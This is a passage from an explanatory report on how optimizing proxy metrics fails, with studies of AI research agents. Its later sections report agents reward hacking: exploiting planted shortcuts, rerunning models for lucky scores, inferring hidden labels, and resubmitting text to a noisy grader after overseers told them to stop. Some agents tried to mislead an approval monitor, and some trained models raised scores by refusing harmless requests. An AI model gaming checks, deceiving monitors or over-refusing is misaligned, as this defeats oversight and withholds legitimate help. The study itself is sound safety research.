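The size of such misses gives a very rough idea of the error to expect for the next new kind of change, because a record of hundreds of changes of only three kinds contains just three observations for this purpose. Adding new kinds of change to the record therefore helps more than adding more of the same kinds. Buyse and colleagues make the same point about trials. Differences in patients and treatments increase confidence in a surrogate if its relation to the outcome stays the same across them, as it did for LDL cholesterol.

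Medical researchers have to test a marker against existing trials, because nobody would give patients a drug they expected to be harmful just to see whether the marker predicted the harm. The owner of a research agent can run such tests deliberately, by trying forty varied changes and measuring both the proxy and the true outcome for each. These should include changes that people expect to raise the score for the wrong reason, such as cutting text into shorter tokens. If those changes raise the proxy as much as real improvements do, the owner learns about the flaw before the agent finds it.

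The proxy can still help people choose what to test when a kind of change isn't in the record. Spotify suggests using model predictions to filter out weak ideas before an experiment on real users. The filter will sometimes reject a good idea, but it won't cause a bad one to be launched as long as the launch decision is based on the true outcome. Persson and colleagues recommend a pilot study with real people, and a larger one when the treatment is more novel or mistakes would be more serious.

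The record also goes out of date. A calibration applies to one version of a language model, and Spotify warns that it may no longer hold six months later. A research agent chooses what kinds of change to try, so if its owner replaces the model that runs it, the new model may propose kinds of change that the record doesn't cover, even though the metric is the same.

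## Estimating how much search the proxy can bear

A record of past changes shows how the proxy performed on a few dozen changes that people chose. An agent may try thousands and keep the one with the highest score, which isn't a typical change. A proxy can therefore be useful up to some amount of search and harmful beyond it, much as a drug's effect can depend on its dose. In kidney disease, the same hormone helped patients at a modest haemoglobin target and harmed them at a high one.

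### Selection on noise alone

Suppose each candidate's score is V + E, where V is its true value and E is an error. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. V and E contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average half of the highest score is true value and half is error.

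| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The score is twice the true value at every level, but more search still helps. Searching a hundred times as many candidates raises the true value only from 1.8 to 2.7, so the returns diminish quickly.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends this to errors that depend on the true value. If V has variance a, E has variance b and their covariance is c, the average true value of very high scorers is about (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) times their score. The numerator is the covariance between true value and score, so if everything is normally distributed, a proxy that correlates positively with the true outcome never becomes harmful, however long the search runs.

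The correlation is weaker among the top-scoring candidates. In the example, it is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.23 among those that score above 5. Someone who studied only an agent's ten highest-scoring results might conclude that the score is worthless, even though selecting on it produced ten good candidates.

### One exploit in a thousand

Now let one candidate in 1,000 be an exploit that scores 10 and is worth −5. The rest are as before. Ordinary candidates practically never score 10, so an exploit wins whenever the search includes one. With n candidates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and

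expected true value = 0.999ⁿ × (value of the best ordinary candidate) − 5 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Candidates | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected true value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.990 × 1.09 − 0.010 × 5 = 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 5 = 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 × 5 = −2.3 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −5.0 |

The winner's true value peaks at about 1.3, with a little over 40 candidates. Beyond about 350 candidates, picking one at random would be better. The winner's average score rises throughout, from 2.3 with 10 candidates to 8.0 with 1,000.

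Validation would probably not reveal the problem. The exploits lower the correlation between score and true value only from 0.71 to 0.65, and a record of forty changes has a 96% chance of containing none of them. The record would need about 3,000 changes for a 95% chance of including at least one. If exploits were ten times rarer, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate would peak later, at somewhat more than 300 candidates, but would still fall to about −2.2 with 10,000.

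These figures also assume that each candidate is an independent draw. An agent that learns from its scores will try more candidates like the ones that scored well, so it can find exploits faster than it would through independent draws, as some real agents have.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with gains and losses on the stock market. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary, whereas with normal distributions both are usually fairly large.

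Heavy-tailed error is therefore much worse for selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, candidates that score above a very high threshold are on average no better than candidates in general. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates keeps rising with the threshold.

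For example, suppose true value is normal, as before, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Candidates that score above 3 have an average true value of about 1.3. That average falls to about 0.3 for scores above 10 and to 0.03 for scores above 100. Selection still finds extreme scores, but they are almost entirely error.

So far the extra search is only useless. It becomes harmful when the largest errors belong to bad candidates. In one case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the lower it is, the larger the error tends to be. With one choice of constants, the average true value of candidates that score above m is close to 1/m² once m is large, so those above 20 are worth only about 0.0025. The paper distinguishes four outcomes as the bar rises without limit:

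| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Average true value of top scorers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | May fade | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | May fade | Falls to its minimum |

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimize if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that measures very good and very bad candidates perfectly but adds normal noise to mediocre ones, those with true values between −1 and 1. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre candidate with a large positive error, so the winner's true value never gets above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out to 1, which doesn't change the conclusion.) A benchmark could behave like this if some mediocre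 training methods gave very erratic results.

They also checked the tails of the score distributions of some reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores of 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. That is reassuring about ordinary answers, but a sample of that size would most likely miss an exploit that occurs once in a million answers.

The tail results describe a limit that a real search may never approach. By their standard, the example with one exploit in a thousand is benign, because no exploit scores above 10. With well over a trillion candidates, an ordinary one would again score highest and be worth 5 or more. That doesn't help someone deciding whether to search 100 candidates or 1,000.

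### Reward model overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was the first paper to carefully measure how true quality changes as search increases. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

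They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To put both on one scale, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original and is zero if it hasn't moved. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

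best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak is at 100 candidates, the formula gives 92% of the peak gain at 1,000 candidates, 74% at 10,000 and none at about 5 million. This decline is far gentler than in the exploit example, where going from 100 to 1,000 candidates turned a gain into a large loss, probably because the gold score averages over many prompts and many kinds of small error, while the example has a single severe error. An owner shouldn't assume that the gain from optimizing a research metric will decline as gradually.

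Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score and reduced the decline that followed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and its "truth" was itself a reward model, so it couldn't detect errors that this gold model shared with its proxies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used correct answers to reasoning problems as the true outcome instead, and found the same rise and fall. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and was down to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers. On a set of harder and more varied problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A search over only 512 answers can therefore go well past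 the point where optimizing a proxy starts to do harm.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small proxies on preferences from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then used the proxies to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, true quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger. With others, it fell from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all.

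### Ways to limit the search

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of candidates the search tries. In the exploit example, stopping at 40 instead of 1,000 raises the expected true value from −2.3 to 1.3. Every score that influences the search has to count toward the cap. If nine agents share their findings, as in Wen and colleagues' study, they are running one search and should have one cap between them.

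A fixed cap does not adjust to what happens during the search. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that uses the progress of the optimization. It studies small artificial worlds, such as grids that a program learns to cross. Each strategy corresponds to a point that records how often the program takes each action in each place, and together these points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Once the program reaches a face of the solid, it can improve the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

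Suppose the owner knows that the directions that most increase the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy by cos φ times the most that a step of that size could. The true reward's direction could be another θ away, so the true reward might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. The rule is to stop at that point. For θ = 30 degrees, that means stopping when a step raises the proxy by less than half of the maximum.

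Without the rule, the true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments, but the proxies were random, so this isn't an estimate of how often real metrics fail. The rule prevented every drop but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy might fall, and the actual true reward would usually have kept improving. If θ is larger than the owner believes, the rule may do no better than unlimited optimization. Nobody can compute this angle for changes to training code, but Karwowski and colleagues note that a few expensive measurements of the true reward can help estimate it.

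Another approach is to keep the optimized system close to known behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually does this by penalizing KL divergence from the original model in the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that in its experiments the penalty acted like early stopping, because it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

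The penalty fails completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because a system can get a huge average score by changing a tiny fraction of its answers. Suppose again that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above a million normally occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A model that produces them once in a million answers raises its average score by 1.5, at a divergence of only 0.00003. With a standard normal error, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 1.1. Limiting the size of each edit a research agent makes has a similar weakness, because changing one line in a scoring script is a very small edit that can greatly raise the score.

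Yu and colleagues penalize unusual candidates individually. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. On unusual answers the network makes larger mistakes, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. This table gives accuracy at its peak and with 512 candidates:

| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics | Harder, varied problems |
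| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removes most of the decline on the mathematics problems. On the harder ones, using the reward model gave worse results than ignoring it and picking the most typical answer. The method assumes that exploits look unusual and good answers don't. This assumption is reasonable for school mathematics, where most good solutions look alike, but a research agent's job is to find something unusual.

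A cruder version is to discard any candidate whose score is too high. In the exploit example, a cutoff of 6 removes every exploit and almost no ordinary candidates, since only about one in 90,000 of them scores above that. The same cutoff would miss an exploit that scored 5.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which means choosing at random among the good options. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the method. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy and picks randomly from the top 10%, for example. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it was there. For a top fraction q, both limits are 1/q times.

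In the exploit example, a random pick from the top 3% has an expected true value of 1.4, slightly better than the best of 40. Exploits make up 0.1% of all candidates, so they are one in thirty of that group. Unlike with best-of-n selection, the expected value doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows, so it would still be 1.4 if an agent tried 10,000. It does fall if q is too small. At 1% it is 1.2, and at 0.1% the whole group consists of exploits.

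Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee holds when there is a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Without such a limit, the only strategy with a guarantee is to imitate the base distribution. Carey tested quantilization on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a program could trap a pinball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers beat pure optimization in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and were somewhat worse in the other two.

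Repeated choices are a serious problem for research agents. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. After a hundred steps, the guarantee is meaningless. The owner could instead apply the method once, to the results of many separate runs, but then the agent's own output is the base distribution. If the agent already optimizes for the score and 5% of its results are exploits, the top 3% may all be exploits.

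| Remedy | What it assumes | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer candidates | Exploits are rare compared with the number tried | The agent learns from its scores and finds them sooner |
| Stopping early | A known limit on how far the proxy differs from the true outcome | The limit is too optimistic |
| Staying close to known behavior | Harmful candidates are unusual | A small change does great harm, or the good ideas are unusual too |
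| Random choice among the best | The base distribution is mostly harmless | Choices repeat, or the base distribution already contains many exploits |

### Measuring the true outcome at several levels of search

Each of these remedies requires choosing a setting, whether a number of candidates, an angle, a penalty or a fraction. The direct way to choose it is to measure the true outcome at different values.

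For best-of-n selection, one sample is enough. Khalaf and colleagues collect candidates with both a proxy score and a true score, and calculate from them where the true value peaks. The principle is simple. Rank M candidates by score, from lowest to highest. The chance that the candidate in position i is the best of n drawn at random is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. Averaging the true values with these weights gives the expected true value of the winner for any n up to M.

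Most of the weight falls on the top scorers, so the owner can skip the expensive measurement for the rest. With 10,000 candidates and n = 100, the top 500 have more than 99% of the weight. With n = 1,000, the top 50 have that much, and the top ten have 65%. With n = 10,000, the estimate would depend on a single candidate, so the sample has to be many times larger than the search it is used to justify.

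A similar calculation works for exploits that nobody has seen yet. If the owner inspects M candidates and finds no exploits, they can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about 3/M. To keep the chance that an exploit wins a search of n candidates below 5%, the rate must be below 0.05/n, so M must be at least 60n. For a search of 100 candidates, the owner would need to inspect 6,000 and find no exploits, though only those with scores high enough to win need a close look.

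Khalaf and colleagues also state that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the true value either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is too strong, so an owner who has found a peak can't assume that the value won't rise again at larger n. Suppose candidates in the bottom half of scores are worth 0, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, those between the 90th and 99.9th are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The expected value of the highest-scoring candidate is then 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.99 with 5,000. The curve does turn once if true value rises and then falls as the score increases, but nobody knows whether that pattern holds at scores no candidate has yet reached.

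An agent's candidates aren't independent draws, so its owner has to run the whole loop to different stopping points:

1. Choose several levels, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 experiments.
2. Run the agent several times at each level, from a fresh start, with as little human help as it will have in use.
3. Measure the true outcome of the version each run keeps, and compare it with the starting version.
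4. Allow no more search than the highest level at which the true outcome was still improving, and less if the results are noisy.
5. Repeat the measurement at the chosen level with new runs, because the level that looked best was probably also lucky.

The owner should test the proxy with much more search than they plan to allow. Suppose the owner in the exploit example plans to allow 100 candidates per search. Twenty test searches of that size have a 14% chance of producing no exploit, in which case the owner would expect a true value of 1.8 instead of 1.1. Five searches of 1,000 candidates have less than a 1% chance of missing the exploits. They require more proxy runs but only 5 measurements of the true outcome instead of 20, and those measurements are usually the main expense.

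The amount of search can be measured by the proxy score as well as by the number of experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked very different when plotted against KL divergence but more alike when plotted against the proxy score. This suggests a second limit, on the score itself. An agent should stop once it passes the highest score at which anyone has checked the true outcome, even if it has run only twenty experiments.

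*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a firm limit on optimization. The paper is right about untested levels of search, because a curve that rises up to 1,000 experiments doesn't determine the result of 10,000. The owner of a narrow metric can at least test those levels, unless the true outcome takes years to appear or can't be measured.

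The resulting limit applies only to the agent and metric used to measure it. A more capable agent may find in fifty experiments an exploit that the old one would have missed in a thousand, so its owner has to measure the curve again.

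## What research agents did with the scores they were given

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 followed research agents through hundreds of experiments and then tested the winning methods on new data. In the April study, the agents had a single score and could check it as often as they liked. For the August study, the researchers designed a score that would be hard to raise with a narrow trick.

### One score and unlimited submissions

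Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model labeled which of two chatbot answers was better, and its labels were often wrong. The agents had to find a way to train a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels.

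The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using about 800 agent-hours and roughly $18,000 in computing and model fees. Each agent started from a different, loosely worded research direction. When the researchers left out the directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and scored lower.

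The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents. The agents could submit to the test set without limit, so it was in effect a validation set (data for choosing between methods), as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 0.97 is therefore due to selecting methods that scored well by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the score, because several quite different methods scored between 0.62 and 0.93.

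As a better test of the methods, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and coding, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. The highest-scoring method worked on both tasks, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. That second method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much worse for code.

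A trial at production scale did not succeed. Wen and colleagues took a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is, combines that estimate with the strong model's own preference between answers, and trains on the corrected labels. Sonnet's score on a held-out test (one that plays no part in the search) improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Its initial preferences were too faint to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew those preferences out badly, since they tried only one way of asking. They may be right, but the planners of CAST explained away earlier drug trials in much the same way.

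### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution test

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. They used patterns in the data that correlated with correct answers but had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. They tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. They also inferred some hidden labels from the scores the server returned.

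None of the researchers had predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Under any looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and did the same things.

Researchers usually catch data shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source. Wen and colleagues had one for every task, but on mathematics and coding the methods that used shortcuts passed it. One shortcut in mathematics was to choose the most common answer to a problem, which was often correct. The out-of-distribution problems came from another collection but presumably kept the same format, with several attempted solutions to each, so the most common answer was still a good guess. The ovarian cancer regression had a similar weakness, because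 all 50 of its hospitals compared the same two treatments.

Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing the winners on new ones. They kept mathematics and coding out of the main search because the agents could solve both without using the weak model's labels.

### A score built from several benchmarks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied some of these lessons in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves badly even though it can behave well, and had agents look for training methods that reduce them. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

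The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks from different sources. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to help with something harmful, the benchmarks used three ways of disguising the requests. A trick that defeats only one disguise is therefore unlikely to be enough for a good score.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

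gap closed = (new score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares. To calculate it for three benchmarks, multiply the three shares and take the cube root.

| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 90%, 80%, 1% | 57% | 19% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |

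An agent that maximizes the ordinary average would keep the method in the top row, while one that maximizes the geometric mean would keep the method in the bottom row. With the geometric mean, an agent also gains most by working on its weakest benchmark. Raising the score on one of the three benchmarks from 10% to 20% multiplies the geometric mean by 1.26, while raising one from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.04.

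Restricting the agents' methods made a large difference for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues ran one search that limited the agents to ordinary supervised training on public data. The best method closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.5% on another, and its overall score was 6%. In the unrestricted search, those figures were 68% and 33%, and the overall score was 26%.

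The geometric mean magnifies noise in the weakest benchmark. Suppose a method closes 50%, 50% and 1% of the three gaps, which gives a score of 14%. If the 1% becomes 3% by chance, the score rises to 20%, while the ordinary average would rise by less than one point. Rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result is therefore more rewarding under the geometric mean than under an average.

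Several other rules protected the score. A method failed, whatever its score, if it damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions enough that the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lay wholly below the untrained model's result. This standard is lenient, because if the interval extends 3 points either side, a model can lose 3 points on a test and still pass.

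The agents' instructions never mentioned a further benchmark, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, its data and its settings. The system froze this paper before anyone saw a result, and a monitoring program rejected the method if the code did not match the text. Clinical trials have a similar rule that outcomes must be named in advance. Both rules prevent anyone from inventing an explanation to fit the result.

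### What the August methods achieved

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
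| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

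For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and another rates the replies. The trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. The audit is the least biased of these tests, because the researchers had already used the hidden benchmark to help choose which method to audit.

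Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures these ideas addressed, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get there. But the people could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 tries, so the result is better evidence that making many tries helps than that any single idea was good.

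A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged model to try to get a higher score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its failure, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

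The researchers also checked whether methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard had safer (lower) audit scores. For two failures, they audited four methods from different parts of the ranking.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

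Nearly all of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than the middle-ranked one, and the bottom-ranked one was significantly worse than no training despite its positive score. The surrogate threshold effect is meant for cases like this, where a small gain on the proxy does not predict a benefit. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the benefit stops growing or only grows slowly. If it stops, half of the search was wasted, though it did no harm.

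The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested. The researchers did not check whether the gains survive the further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally go through.

### When the agents had only one benchmark

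Chen and colleagues tested whether the combination of benchmarks mattered by having a team of agents reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

They then repeated the test on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents had a different benchmark to improve, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved its own benchmark. Across the three benchmarks a team had not seen, its winning method's average change was within 0.03 of zero, with one benchmark rising and the other two falling.

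Much of the available improvement came from refusing more requests. A model that refuses everything gets an excellent score on a benchmark made only of harmful requests. On one such benchmark, the methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required minimum of 58%. Without that check, an agent would have kept the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

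The same thing happened when agents worked on ten failures at once. The score came from the Petri audit, and twelve agents searched for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the check for refusals. The best method that passed reached 21.6. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the refusal check.

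Both winners ended up right at the limit. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the limit was a refusal score of 1.024 on a scale from 1 to 10. The winner's estimated score was 1.047, and it passed only because the bottom of its confidence interval touched the limit. The excess is tiny, but an agent that searches for the highest score within a limit on side effects will tend to use up the whole limit, including the allowance for measurement error.

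These runs also needed a different formula, because a geometric mean over ten failures becomes zero if a single one does not improve. The researchers took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. Under this formula, a small improvement on one more failure can lower the score. A method that closes 50% of the gap on nine failures and leaves the tenth unchanged scores 0.9 × 50% = 45%. If it also closes 1% of the gap on the tenth, its score drops to 34%. Improving the tenth failure raises the score only if the method closes more than about 17% of that gap. This seems not to have mattered much, since nine of the ten best accepted methods on the 32-billion model improved all ten failures. Still, anyone who designs a score for an agent should check with a few made-up results that better results always score higher.

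In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimizing its score on the same audit that produced these figures, so the 65% probably overstates how close it came to the released model.

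### Resubmitting until the score improves

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, studied three of its own runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours, submitted findings to a shared leaderboard, and could read one another's work. During the runs, the team copied an agent's conversation, asked the copy what it was trying to do, and had another model judge how well the answer matched the real purpose.

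One task was to teach a model sets of linked concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The questioning revealed that one agent had stopped using its practice data and was tuning directly against the hidden test. Another had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in a row to benefit from that noise. These behaviors did not spoil the overall result, but they could not be detected from the score.

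Another task had no objective measure. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post on how much Claude's opinions have influenced AI safety researchers, and a language model graded the post. After about 150 submissions, the content had hardly changed. The agents had found that grades for the same text varied, so they resubmitted it until it got a high grade. They kept doing this even after the team told them to go back to research. The same thing happened in a second run with a different Claude model.

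One agent in that second run did return to real work after restarting with an empty memory, and began collecting data from a research forum. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to chasing the score. This is a single incident, but it suggests the public ranking was part of the cause of the score-chasing. The team admits that the instructions may also have contributed. They fixed the blog post's conclusion in advance, so an agent could reasonably infer that it didn't matter whether the argument was true.

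The most successful run had a useless metric. The agents' task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) that would survive later training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a backdoor that random retraining did not remove. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way.

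The team interprets this to mean that once the agents could no longer raise the score, they were free to pursue its purpose. That fits the evidence, but the task may matter just as much. The obvious way to make a durability test harder is to attack the backdoor more strongly, but it is far less clear how to build a harder test of a blog post. Owners can't count on an agent to replace a saturated metric with a better one, though they can stop ranking submissions once further gains are within the noise.

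### How often agents take a shortcut

These cases were found by close inspection. To measure how common the behavior is, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three small prediction tasks and counted how often agents used them. The agent could see its score on a public test. A hidden test, with the shortcut removed, showed whether the gain was real.

In one task, each record belonged to an entity such as a user, and each user had their own offset that the other data could not predict. The same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning the general pattern. The hidden test had only new users. In a second task, the public test contained near-copies of training records. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so the honest result was 50% accuracy and a report that there was nothing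 to learn.

Judges classed 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's figure is misleading because the agent often logged no experiments. In the runs where it logged any, the rate was 46.8%.

| Condition | Share of runs classed as reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Same users in training and public test | 82.5% |
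| Near-copies in the public test | 72.5% |
| Coin-flip labels | 16.3% |
| 100 records | 70.7% |
| 10,000 records | 52.7% |
| 100,000 records | 47.9% |
| No warning in the instructions | 60.2% |
| Warning against shortcuts | 54.0% |

Agents took the shortcuts less often as the datasets grew, probably because a legitimate pattern is easier to find in more data. A warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcuts slightly more often after the warning. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Six of the seven agents usually noticed the problem and used the shortcut anyway.

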